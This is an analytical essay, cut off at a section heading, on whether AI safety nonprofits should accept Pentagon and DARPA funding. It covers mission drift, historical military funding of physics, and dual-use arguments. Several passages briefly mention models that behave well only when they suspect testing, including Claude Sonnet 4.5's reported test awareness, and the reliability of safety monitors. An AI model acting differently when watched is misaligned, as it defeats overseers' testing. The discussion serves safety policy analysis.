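Research can drift toward military uses without anyone ordering a researcher to work on weapons. Suppose a nonprofit researcher wants to know whether an AI model can recognise when a task is beyond its abilities. AI Forge seems to fit because DARPA wants models that can do this and stop to ask for guidance. She joins a university's bid. But DARPA asks about following "operator intent" in national security work, so her part of the proposal describes an intelligence analyst, when she might otherwise have described a doctor.

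The programme's governing council then chooses among the proposals. If it prefers the ideas that best fit a military need, applicants will learn over several rounds to offer more of them, even if the council never rejects a proposal for being too civilian. DARPA does look beyond scientific merit. In its June call, it asked universities about their partnerships with defence contractors, whether they could support classified research, and their record of "transition", meaning getting research into use. It wanted the answers for a directory of interested universities, so the questions don't prove that a university without such ties would be turned down.

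A winning team has twelve months to produce something it can demonstrate. Marge's diagram of the programme shows the security agencies supplying use cases and "operationally-relevant data", and the projects delivering demonstrations, prototypes and "transition targets", presumably places where an agency could use the results. With a deadline to meet and a military dataset available, our researcher will probably test her method on that dataset. Her findings about uncertainty may apply to any model, but the tool she builds will suit the analyst.

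The funding ends after a year. GovSignals tells universities that they can submit revised ideas in later rounds if the ideas fit the new challenges. By the end of the year, the nonprofit may have hired two engineers to build the prototype, and their jobs depend on another award. Staff who dislike military work may have left, and others may have joined because they like it. A different group of people would then write the next proposal, and they may not feel that the nonprofit's research has drifted.

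Civilian funders can cause drift in all these ways too. Military funding differs because the drift is toward battlefield uses. A researcher who already wanted to make AI reliable for soldiers wouldn't be drifting by doing that work.

### What the Pentagon asks for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined how the Pentagon words its calls for research proposals. They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. Discarding files that weren't PDFs left 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

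There were far too many calls to read, so they used software to find the interesting ones. They built a searchable database and used a clustering program to group calls with nearly identical titles, which let them follow a recurring programme from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes by which words tend to occur together. They then read a selection closely.

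Their main finding is that the Pentagon asks for military relevance even when it funds basic research. For example, the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds university scientists, invites "blue sky" research but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". The fellowship also aims to train students for the defence workforce. In a different call, the Army Research Office suggested that research on laser sensing could help artillery crews find targets.

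Widder and colleagues also found a funding call that linked basic research directly to applied work. It offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of connected military devices, and described further funding for applied research under an "Enhanced Program". The Pentagon spent about three times as much on applied as on basic research in 2022, so a team that wanted to grow would have an obvious reason to move toward applied work.

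The clearest sign of drift in the study is the change in the fellowship's neuroscience topic. In 2016 the Pentagon was interested in how soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and in brain-machine interfaces that could help people recover from brain injuries. In later years it wanted neuroscience to inspire new kinds of AI, and brain-machine interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems. The programme was still officially basic research, but a neuroscientist who applied every few years would have had good reason to write more about AI and less about recovery.

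Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring argument they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, point out a flaw that would stop it working in military conditions, and offer money to fix the flaw. In a 2021 call, for instance, officials credited reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) with "dramatic success" at games such as chess, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. DARPA justifies AI Forge in much the same way, by describing commercial AI as powerful but opaque and brittle. Many safety researchers would agree with that description, so they could join the programme without changing their views.

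But researchers also shape what the military wants by telling it what is possible, so Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment". In 2018 Pentagon officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several funding calls barred applicants from using the technique, which is the basis of today's AI models. A few years later, AI appeared throughout the calls, including those for materials science and applied mathematics. The Pentagon had largely followed universities and companies.

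### What the study leaves open

A grant call describes the research a funder wants, but the winner may do something else. A mathematician can add a paragraph about military uses to her proposal, win the grant and do the research she had already planned. Widder and colleagues didn't examine the projects the Pentagon then funded, and they suggest studying contract records as a next step. They describe their analysis as "indicative" and don't claim to have surveyed all the calls.

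The paper's choice of documents also limits its conclusions. Its section on battlefield AI draws on a search of DARPA's calls for the term "AI", which returned 101 results, and discusses those that explicitly mentioned battlefield use. This is a reasonable way to learn what DARPA imagines AI doing in war, but it can't show how common such calls are. The paper also doesn't compare DARPA's calls with civilian ones. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder, asks applicants how their work will benefit society, and scientists have long known how to make their answers sound useful.

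The authors openly oppose military funding. In the acknowledgements they drily thank Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that helped inspire the paper. Gururaja discloses that military funding partly supports his work, though not this project. He could evidently still criticise the Pentagon in print, which counts against the strongest fears about how such money affects researchers.

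The paper also cites earlier research by Gururaja and others on what happened in a field, not just what the calls asked for. They found that the Pentagon used to fund language processing patiently, then switched to judging projects by benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores. The switch changed the field's course and culture. Research drifted toward whatever researchers could measure, which has no necessary connection to weapons. Safety nonprofits should take this drift seriously because some of the failures that worry them most, such as a model that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching, are hard to capture in a benchmark.

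### Is 6.1 money like a civilian science grant?

Defenders of military funding reply that 6.1 money, the Pentagon's budget for basic research, is much the same as an NSF grant. One defender of AICRAFT, DARPA's small alignment project, used this argument against a critic who wanted researchers to stay away. Both kinds of funding pay for science that isn't aimed at a specific product, and researchers can usually publish the results. On this view, anyone who objects to 6.1 research should object to basic research in general.

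The argument is right about what researchers may do with their results, but less so about who chooses the questions. The U.S. Code's *Research and development projects*, the law that governs Pentagon research, requires even a basic project to relate to weapon systems and other military needs or be "of potential interest" to the department. NSF can fund a project that has no conceivable military interest. The Pentagon's test is loose enough to cover most of computer science, so it probably excludes very little, but it gives officials a reason to favour one good proposal over another.

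A 6.1 label also describes a budget line, not the terms of a particular project. A multi-year fellowship that lets a professor follow her curiosity differs greatly from a one-year project on a challenge the funder wrote, even if the same line pays for both. AI Forge resembles the one-year project, whatever its budget category.

### Two AI Forge questions with civilian money

Comparing military-funded research with an imagined civilian project helps show how much the funder matters. In one of its June interpretability challenges, DARPA sought methods that establish which internal mechanism causes a model's decision and that let operators predict how the mechanism will behave under stress. Many current methods can show only that some part of a model is active when the model behaves in a certain way.

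A team with civilian money would begin in the same way as one with military money, using the same mathematics and code. Suppose it finds a pattern of activity inside a model that appears whenever the model gives a confident answer. The researchers would suppress the pattern, leave everything else alone, and check whether the confidence disappears. They would then add the pattern where it is normally absent. If both changes had the predicted effect on questions the team hadn't used before, it would have good evidence that the pattern causes the confidence.

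The projects would differ in what they tested and when they stopped. DARPA wants teams to measure interpretability methods on "mission-relevant benchmarks", so the AI Forge team might use a model that sorts intelligence reports, while the civilian team might choose one that reads X-rays. The AI Forge team would also need to produce something an operator could use. It would therefore have good reason to choose a rough tool that predicts most failures over a slow, exact explanation of one mechanism, although a scientist might learn more from the explanation. Even so, DARPA's challenge allows for civilian uses. DARPA suggests applying the same methods to models trained on scientific data, to find ideas that human scientists have missed.

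Another of the June challenges was about AI systems that fail only after a long series of steps. DARPA wanted to trace such a failure to its cause without looking inside the model, as customers who buy access to a company's model often must. A research team could record every step an AI agent takes, return to a point before the failure, change one thing and run the agent again. Because the same model can act differently on each run, the team would have to repeat this many times to estimate which early event made the failure likely. A hospital that used an agent to order supplies would want the same method.

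The funder could make a bigger difference to what counts as a failure. Suppose an AI agent that manages shipments stops one because it suspects the cargo is for an illegal purpose. A military team might record a failure because the agent didn't do what its operator intended. A civilian safety team might record a success, or treat the case as a separate question about when an agent should refuse. If the team later trained a monitor on those records, the monitor would learn the team's definition. But a company might define failure the same way the military does, so civilian funding wouldn't guarantee a different definition.

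For both questions, the method would be nearly the same with either funder. Most of the difference would be in the examples, the definition of failure and the finished tool. This supports the defenders of military funding more than the critics. If the AI Forge team published its code, a civilian team could use it with X-rays instead of intelligence reports.

DARPA steers research more strongly in a challenge on continual learning, which means letting a model go on learning from new data while it is in use. An enemy could corrupt such a model by feeding it false data. The challenge is about security and does not mention targets or weapons. In it, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make the process secure. A safety researcher might want to study whether the risks outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone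 should deploy such a system at all, but a proposal to do so would be unlikely to win this money because DARPA has already taken a position.

By November the programme had new challenges for its second round. GovSignals lists nine, down from fifteen in June, and the five on interpretability have become two, on predicting failures and on finding their causes. Three of the programme's four headline questions now refer to missions, but the June report already often referred to missions, so this is weak evidence of a drift toward military operations within six months. The fourth question, on interpretability, is whether people can detect failures early, establish their causes and correct them, which a hospital could also use unchanged.

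The second round also has a separate challenge on controlling AI systems that do research and development by themselves. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most important problems in the field, because an AI that helps build its successors could become hard to oversee. The challenge suggests that the Pentagon's interests can move toward those of safety researchers as well as away from them.

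### Did military money redirect physics?

The longest record of how military funding affects a science comes from American physics. *Physics in the 20th Century* (Kaiser, 2020), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, cites figures from the historian Paul Forman showing that the military provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Forman argued in 1987 that this support changed the direction of physics by drawing physicists toward the techniques and devices that the armed forces wanted.

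In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on technological uses of quantum resonances. This field, quantum electronics, led to the laser. The office's scientists thought its techniques were transforming microwave technology, which the military used for radar. A funder that convenes the first big conference in a new field has more influence over it than one that only chooses among the proposals it receives. But a field that develops around military interests can still produce technology used far beyond the military, as the laser has been.

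The historian Daniel Kevles described the same period differently in *Cold war and hot physics*. He wrote that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and that physics "flourished" under them. The branches with direct military uses grew, but so did high-energy particle physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter. In his view, the result was a more diverse science that was also part of the country's national security research.

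Much of this is compatible with Forman's account, since Kevles agrees that physics became tied to national security. It is harder to know what physics would have looked like without military funding. If civilian agencies had spent as much, physicists might have worked less on microwave devices and more on other things, but if nobody else had, there might have been less physics of every kind. Because 98% of the money came from one source, there was hardly any independently funded academic physics for comparison.

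Safety nonprofits are better placed than the physicists were to notice whether military funding is changing their research. Philanthropists pay for most of their work, so a nonprofit that tried one DARPA project could compare it with its other research and see if the two began to diverge. University researchers who need expensive computing are closer to the physicists' position, particularly at universities that already rely on Pentagon funding.

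### When Congress demanded military relevance

In 1969 Congress tried to stop the Pentagon from funding research that had little to do with defence. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, complained that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research outside its mission, according to Physics Today. Pentagon officials replied that much of the research met current or potential military needs. Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Pentagon from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

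The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969), which called the measure the Fulbright Amendment after another senator, reported that it could end most of Harvard's Pentagon research grants "but probably won't". The national results fit that prediction. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the armed services had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or roughly 7%. These accounted for $8.8 million of that year's research money, about 2% of the total. DARPA, then called ARPA, disqualified none of its projects.

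The projects that the military dropped show how much freedom its funding had allowed. The Navy had paid for 14 years of research on preventing tooth decay, and ended it after deciding that most sailors didn't serve long enough for the work to matter. The Army stopped supporting a piece of pure mathematics after 15 years. The Air Force decided to cancel 26 nuclear physics projects because they were better suited to civilian agencies. The Army's long support for the mathematics before 1969 suggests that military money doesn't inevitably pull research toward battlefield uses.

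So many of the other projects may have survived because most of the research had a direct military purpose, which would support Forman, or because officials could find a military purpose for almost anything. The audit gives more support to the second explanation. The Pentagon issued no detailed criteria, and reviewers disagreed widely about what the law meant. The Navy's first reviewers disqualified five of 200 general physics projects, but the final review disqualified 47. Army headquarters reinstated half of the 28 projects its field offices had rejected. GAO also questioned several of ARPA's behavioural science projects, including one worth nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for researchers.

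During the review, the Pentagon required a plain-language statement of each project's military purpose. If an official could write one for a project that had begun without a military purpose, the statement is poor evidence of what the scientists were doing. The same caution applies to the funding calls that Widder and colleagues read, because the Pentagon still needs a military reason for its basic research. Some of the battlefield language may be meant to satisfy Congress and senior officials and have little effect on the research.

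The strict rule didn't last. In May 1970 the House voted to drop it for the following year, and the House Armed Services Committee called it "fraught with danger", according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*. Meanwhile the Pentagon applied the rule more widely than the law required, stopping some projects funded with money left over from earlier years. In October 1970 Congress adopted a softer test (U.S. Code, 2013). A project needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense (U.S. Code, 2011). Congress rewrote that section in the 1990s, and the present standard of "potential interest" is about as loose.

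For a safety nonprofit, the episode is reassuring about the people who run research programmes, who seem to have protected most of their scientists, but less so about Congress. The mathematician lost his funding after 15 years because senators disagreed about what the Pentagon should pay for, and even a sympathetic programme manager couldn't have promised that he would keep it. The auditors noted that NSF had requested a larger budget for 1971, partly to take over good projects that the Pentagon had dropped. A nonprofit that lost its military funding today would need another funder willing to do the same.

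### Measuring the pull today

Counting military-funded papers shows how common the funding is, but not whether the researchers would have studied something else without it. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (Cook, 2021) examined five years of papers from two conferences on AI in games and found 28 with military funding or authors from military organisations, 15 of them in the most recent year. Cook, who wants such conferences to turn away military work, thinks the true number is higher because most papers don't state their funding.

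A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won military funding with those who narrowly missed it, and follow what both groups published over the next five years. If the winners moved toward military problems and the others didn't, the funding would be the likely reason. AI Forge would suit such a study because each round sets out its questions in advance and will produce many teams that narrowly miss out. But the study would require the losing teams' names and proposals, and DARPA hasn't yet named even the winners.

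## Does safety research make weapons easier to field, and would refusing prevent that?

Anyone, including a military, can use a published interpretability method, so a safety nonprofit may help the military without taking its money. For people who oppose AI weapons, this is a harder problem than mission drift. Commanders hesitate to let AI control weapons partly because nobody can be sure what it will do, and research that makes AI dependable removes that reason to hesitate, regardless of who funds it.

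### If unreliability is what holds weapons back

Unreliability is one reason Anthropic gives for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, and people who want the military to benefit from AI also see it as an obstacle. In *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, Caleb Withers and two co-authors argue that AI has so far been too weak for most serious military work, but that as models improve, "the binding constraint will become trust". Agencies now limit what a model can see and do. For example, a model that helps plan an operation can't give the orders. *Off Target* expects growing pressure to loosen these limits, because a planning model is more useful when connected to the command system. But commanders would first need confidence in the model's alignment, so if alignment research succeeds, armed forces are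 likely to give AI more authority.

Making a weapon safer can increase total harm if the military then uses it much more. Suppose targeting software makes a serious mistake on 2% of missions, so the military uses it on only 1,000 missions a year, with 20 serious mistakes. Researchers then cut the rate to 0.5%, and commanders trust the software enough to use it on 10,000 missions, with 50 serious mistakes. The total would have fallen only if use had grown less than fourfold. The number of strikes that go as planned would also rise about tenfold, which matters to anyone who objects to those strikes too. But if the software replaced human crews who made more mistakes, the extra missions could save lives.

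DARPA's ASIMOV programme has funded research on how well autonomous weapons could keep to ethical standards. The New Republic reported that DARPA allotted the programme $5 million in its 2024 budget request, with $22 million to follow in 2025. A good test might block a weapon by showing that it isn't fit to use, but it could also make a weapon that passed easier to field, because the weapon would be easier to defend in public.

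The dual-use worry, though, applies to the research no matter who funds it. If a nonprofit publishes a general method, the Pentagon can use it for free, even if a philanthropist paid for the work. Someone who finds this worry decisive should therefore want the nonprofit to keep the method secret or stop the work, and few people in AI safety would go that far. A less drastic option is for the nonprofit to decline to adapt the method for weapons, since a general method usually needs a lot of adaptation before it is useful in one.

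### The "military-grade" argument

AE Studio thinks the military's need for dependable systems is good for alignment. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) disputes the common view that alignment is a tax, meaning it slows a company down while its rivals get ahead. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, but the labs adopted it largely because it made the models much more useful. He lists ten newer papers with similar results, including one in which a small model improved a larger one by correcting its mistakes.

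Rosenblatt wanted the government to pay for unusual alignment ideas that other funders neglect, as DARPA has done for risky projects in other fields. When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT a year later, it argued that an army can't field a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, so military requirements should bring alignment research more money than philanthropy can.

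DARPA has since started funding this kind of work, as Rosenblatt hoped, but its AI Forge projects are still small compared with what philanthropists give the larger nonprofits.

Two of Rosenblatt's own comparisons also illustrate the dual-use worry. In both, research made a weapon work better, and far more armed forces ended up using it. Military leaders at first dismissed the designers of the F-16, a light fighter, as naïve, but air forces around the world then bought the plane because it fought so well. Military research also turned precision guidance from million-dollar prototypes into affordable parts.

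Withers and his co-authors give a stronger reason for the military to care about alignment. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error because ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote, but they can't do the same with a large neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. A misaligned system is also worse than a merely unreliable one, because making it more capable can make the problem worse. For example, if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will find more of them.

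Testing may not reveal the problem either. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. Withers and his co-authors expect competition to keep the labs from spending enough on such problems, and they want DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation to make up the shortfall. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic AI safety funder that also supports Epoch AI, paid for the paper.

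But the Pentagon may not insist on alignment. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which the CNAS paper quotes, says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the Pentagon believes this, it may buy alignment research, but it won't wait for the results. That weakens AE Studio's argument that military requirements will force progress on alignment. It also weakens the dual-use worry, because unreliability is less of an obstacle if the Pentagon will field unreliable systems anyway.

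Some supporters of alignment funding also want a deadlier military. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, former Pentagon official Beall (2025) called for alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and said that the Pentagon "needs to be twice as lethal at half the cost". He sees no conflict between these goals because he wants the United States to win a military race with China and also to keep control of its own machines. A nonprofit that shares only his aim of keeping control could still work with him, but it should expect him to use its results for both aims.

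### Does the word "safety" lower the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the labs' risk forecasts, thinks AI safety work can help militaries field weapons even when it doesn't make any system more reliable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Myers West argue that labs and AI safety groups have borrowed safety engineering terms and weakened their meanings, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Officials may then think a system meets military standards when nobody has tested it against them.

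Engineers call a system safe if it doesn't cause intolerable harm to people or their surroundings, even when it works exactly as its designers intended. In AI, "safety" often means alignment with what people intend. A drone that always hits the building its operator chose would be aligned in this sense, regardless of who was inside.

The meaning of "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether it could detect and respond to it, but AI companies use the term for trying to get harmful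 answers out of a model.

Khlaaf and Myers West also ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

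Engineers turn such limits into standards for particular parts of a system. One common scale has four levels. The strictest allows a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten. A monitor that caught 95% of an AI agent's dangerous actions would reach only the loosest level. Khlaaf and Myers West found no comparable numbers in the labs' frameworks, which make broad claims such as that a model won't cause a large catastrophe.

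This criticism of the labs' language is convincing, and it applies to nonprofits too. If a nonprofit told the Pentagon that a model had "passed a safety evaluation", an officer could easily conclude that the model was fit for a job the evaluation never covered.

The claim that this language has led the military to lower its standards is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how a Pentagon task force tested models for general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation, even though the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. That shows the Pentagon was in a hurry, but not that a lab's choice of words misled anyone, and the 2026 strategy openly accepts imperfect alignment.

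Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many of the AI safety field's concerns as speculative. But a model that can detect when it is being tested is a practical problem for traditional testing too, because it may behave well only during the test. The military would need both the old standards and the newer research.

### The argument over AICRAFT

AE Studio's call for AICRAFT applicants started a brief, sharp argument among its readers. One reader, who described themselves as strongly anti-war, thought a forum on AI safety shouldn't welcome the military at all. They argued that armed forces are the most likely to misuse AI and to build dangerous AI on purpose, and that better alignment would let them build more dangerous systems without losing control of them. They compared the call to an oil company recruiting help with greener drilling at an environmental conference. They added that alignment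 with a military isn't enough, and that an AI also needs firm principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour.

A defender of the project replied that the objector cared more about avoiding complicity than about consequences. The defender argued that if alignment researchers refuse its money, the Pentagon will build its AI systems anyway, with fewer and less talented people working on alignment, and that this would produce the badly aligned military AI that everyone should fear most. The defender added that the Pentagon has more reason than the labs to solve alignment, because it can't deploy systems that behave unpredictably. The defender also called giving AI firm principles a wish rather than a technical proposal.

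That last point is unfair. According to the CNAS paper, leading developers now write explicit specifications of whom a model should obey and what limits it should observe, and try to train the model to follow them. The real difficulty is finding a buyer, because a model strongly committed to peace would refuse much of what an army asked of it, and the Pentagon has already asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse.

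The defender's two main claims also conflict if they are about the same system. If the Pentagon can't deploy unpredictable systems, refusing to make them predictable would keep some of them out of service, which is what the objector wants. If the Pentagon will deploy them anyway, it needs alignment less than the defender supposes. Both claims can be true if they are about different systems. The Pentagon might use an imperfect model on intelligence reports straight away but wait for better evidence before letting one choose targets. In that case, the argument for taking part is strong for the intelligence model and weak for the weapon.

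Another reader asked what kind of alignment the funders had in mind. Making today's models more dependable is a different goal from aligning systems that outperform people. AE Studio answered that it wanted many kinds of ideas, which is reassuring about the pilots but gives little indication of what DARPA would choose to expand.

### What "they will build it anyway" can prove

Suppose a project would produce a benefit B and a harm H, and that other people would do a share r of the work if the nonprofit refused. If it accepts, the world gets B − H. If it refuses, the world still gets r × (B − H). Accepting therefore makes a difference of:

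(1 − r) × (B − H)

When others would do nearly all of the work, r is close to 1 and accepting makes little difference. A high r reduces the benefit as much as the harm, so it can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Anyone who argues that accepting is harmless because "they will build it anyway" therefore can't also claim the full benefit of the project.

The defender's argument needs something more specific, which is that others would cause most of the harm but wouldn't supply most of the benefit. If others would supply a share b of the benefit and cause a share h of the harm, the effect of accepting becomes:

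(1 − b) × B − (1 − h) × H

Here are some examples in arbitrary units.

| Benefit (B) | Harm (H) | Benefit others would supply | Harm others would cause | Benefit added by accepting | Harm added by accepting | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| 100 | 60 | 90% | 90% | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 60 | 100 | 90% | 90% | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 60 | 100 | 50% | 90% | 30 | 10 | +20 |
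| 100 | 60 | 90% | 50% | 10 | 30 | −20 |

In the first three rows, the two shares are equal, and accepting is good only if the project is good. In the fourth row, the project does more harm than good overall, but accepting still helps because most of the harm would happen anyway. The defender had this situation in mind, and it could arise when the military already uses a system and will go on using it. Suppose a nonprofit designs a check that stops an armed drone from firing when it loses contact with its operator. The drone is in service with or without the check, so the nonprofit adds little harm and may prevent some accidents.

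When the military is holding back a weapon until it becomes reliable, the same improvement produces both the benefit and the harm. If nobody else could make the weapon reliable, nobody else could remove the obstacle to fielding it, so b and h would both be low. The fourth row therefore doesn't describe this case.

The last row shows how accepting funding for a good project can be a bad decision. Suppose philanthropists would pay for most of an interpretability project anyway, but the Pentagon couldn't adapt the method to a weapon without the nonprofit's staff. Accepting the Pentagon's money would then advance the research only slightly while greatly helping the Pentagon develop the weapon.

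Refusal can also delay the work. If another team would do it a year later, r is zero for the first year and close to 1 after that. The delay has some value if governments use it to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, but little otherwise.

### How quickly did others replace Anthropic?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best recent evidence on how easily other companies can replace an AI lab, although the Pentagon, not Anthropic, ended Claude's use. OpenAI signed its classified-network deal on the day of the break. By 10 September, about six months later, the Pentagon had moved roughly 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters the work on Palantir's systems had moved months before. He claimed users there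 liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

The Pentagon had a choice of replacements on its unclassified systems too. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon still missed its target of removing Anthropic's products by the end of August because so many systems relied on Claude, according to a BBC report summarised by the Korean site iNews24 (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar and Michael both had reason to make the switch sound easy, but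 nobody disputes that it happened.

Smaller companies also gained. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence AI start-ups. One was Smack Technologies, a 19-person company whose software shortens military planning that normally takes months. Another, EdgeRunner AI, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and got it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive suspected a connection but said he couldn't prove one.

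So r was close to 1 within months for ordinary military uses of a frontier model. The dispute may have left the Pentagon with more AI suppliers than it would otherwise have had. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, so the next company to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic did.

Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities, was harder to replace, so the company had more power to withhold it. In May, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Martin. Officials kept discussing Mythos with the company while they removed Claude.

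Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage, is an older example. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* describes how a group of academics urged Google in 2018 to end its Maven contract and promise not to develop military technology. Maven now runs on Palantir's software and uses models from OpenAI and xAI, so it didn't need Google to survive. That doesn't show how much time or quality the Pentagon would have lost without Google at the start.

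Research may be harder to replace than a product, because alignment specialists are scarce. But far more universities answered DARPA's AI Forge call than the agency expected to fund, so if a nonprofit turned down a place on one team, another team would probably take the money and do similar work. The nonprofit's decision would matter most if its staff had a skill other teams lacked. Refusing would then reduce both the harm and the benefit of the research.

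### Refusing whatever others would do

Some people refuse military money because they don't want to be complicit. They think it is wrong to take part in a wrong even if it would happen without them, just as a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver ready. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the value of r.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has refused all military funding, even for harmless projects, since he finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, when the only money on offer was for work on smart cruise missiles. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that his refusal was "a testimony, and a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". He agreed that armed forces pay for some virtuous research, but taking that money would make it harder for other people to see what he stood for.

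Kuipers's rule against all military funding is stricter than most arguments about complicity require. Someone could refuse to work on missiles but accept a military grant for medical research without helping to harm anyone. Kuipers refuses both partly to influence other people, which only works if they notice. A nonprofit that quietly declined to apply to DARPA would avoid complicity but wouldn't be giving testimony in Kuipers's sense.

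Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Why I took military funding* (2016), she argued that any community has to secure its own survival, partly by making sure that nobody thinks it worth attacking. If defence is a legitimate public purpose, helping with it isn't automatically complicity in a wrong. That is a good answer to someone who objects to all military work, but it is less help to someone who accepts the need for defence and thinks a particular war or weapon is wrong.

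In the 1980s thousands of American scientists refused money for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that by 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to work on it, including majorities in 59 physics departments. A 1986 report reprinted by OPN, an optics magazine, says that 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed. Computer scientists refused too. A 1985 statement from the UC Berkeley CS Division carried eight names, including the well-known theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum.

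The signers wanted to avoid taking part in the programme themselves, but they also hoped their refusal would persuade Congress and the public to oppose it. In the pledge text published by the American Physical Society (APS), they called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". They warned that taking its money would lend it their universities' names when officials wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress.

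Officials did value prestigious names. According to Science for the People, a magazine for politically active scientists, James Ionson, who ran the programme's science office, said in 1986 that he was trying to sell something to Congress and that a named researcher at MIT gave him "something real to sell". The programme could find another physicist to do the calculations more easily than it could replace MIT's reputation. In the formula, r can therefore be high for someone's work and low for their reputation. The same would be true of a well-known safety nonprofit. DARPA could probably find another group to do METR's work on a project, but METR's name would make the project easier to defend to sceptics.

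Physics Today reported that the Pentagon's share of physics funding kept growing as physicists signed the pledge. Opponents of the programme didn't all oppose research on it. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 62% opposed deploying the system and 23% favoured it, but 77% supported basic laboratory research on it. Physicists at government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter that didn't promise to refuse funds, because many of them had little say over who paid for their work, and for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign.

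Even some critics of the programme disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina had deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. The pledge was voluntary, but a graduate student whose professors had all signed might not have felt free to take the money. A nonprofit's director faces the same difficulty, since a rule against military funding also binds employees who see nothing wrong with taking it.

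Someone who refuses on principle can also lose their job without changing anything at the company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes months spent asking senior colleagues and other respected figures in AI to help stop Google from signing a military deal without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Nearly all declined, and Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Although the campaign failed to stop the deal, someone who believes the deal was wrong can still think it better not to have worked for the company that signed it.

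A nonprofit that refuses military funding to avoid complicity can still study the same models with a philanthropist's money and publish its findings, even though the Pentagon will be able to use them.

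## Do staff, recruits and the public object?

If a nonprofit's director decides to accept military money, the staff still have to be willing to do the research, and donors, officials and other researchers will judge the decision too. Frontier labs have faced far more objections to military work than nonprofits have. Google employees stopped one military contract in 2018 but failed to stop a much broader one in 2026.

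### The protests at the labs

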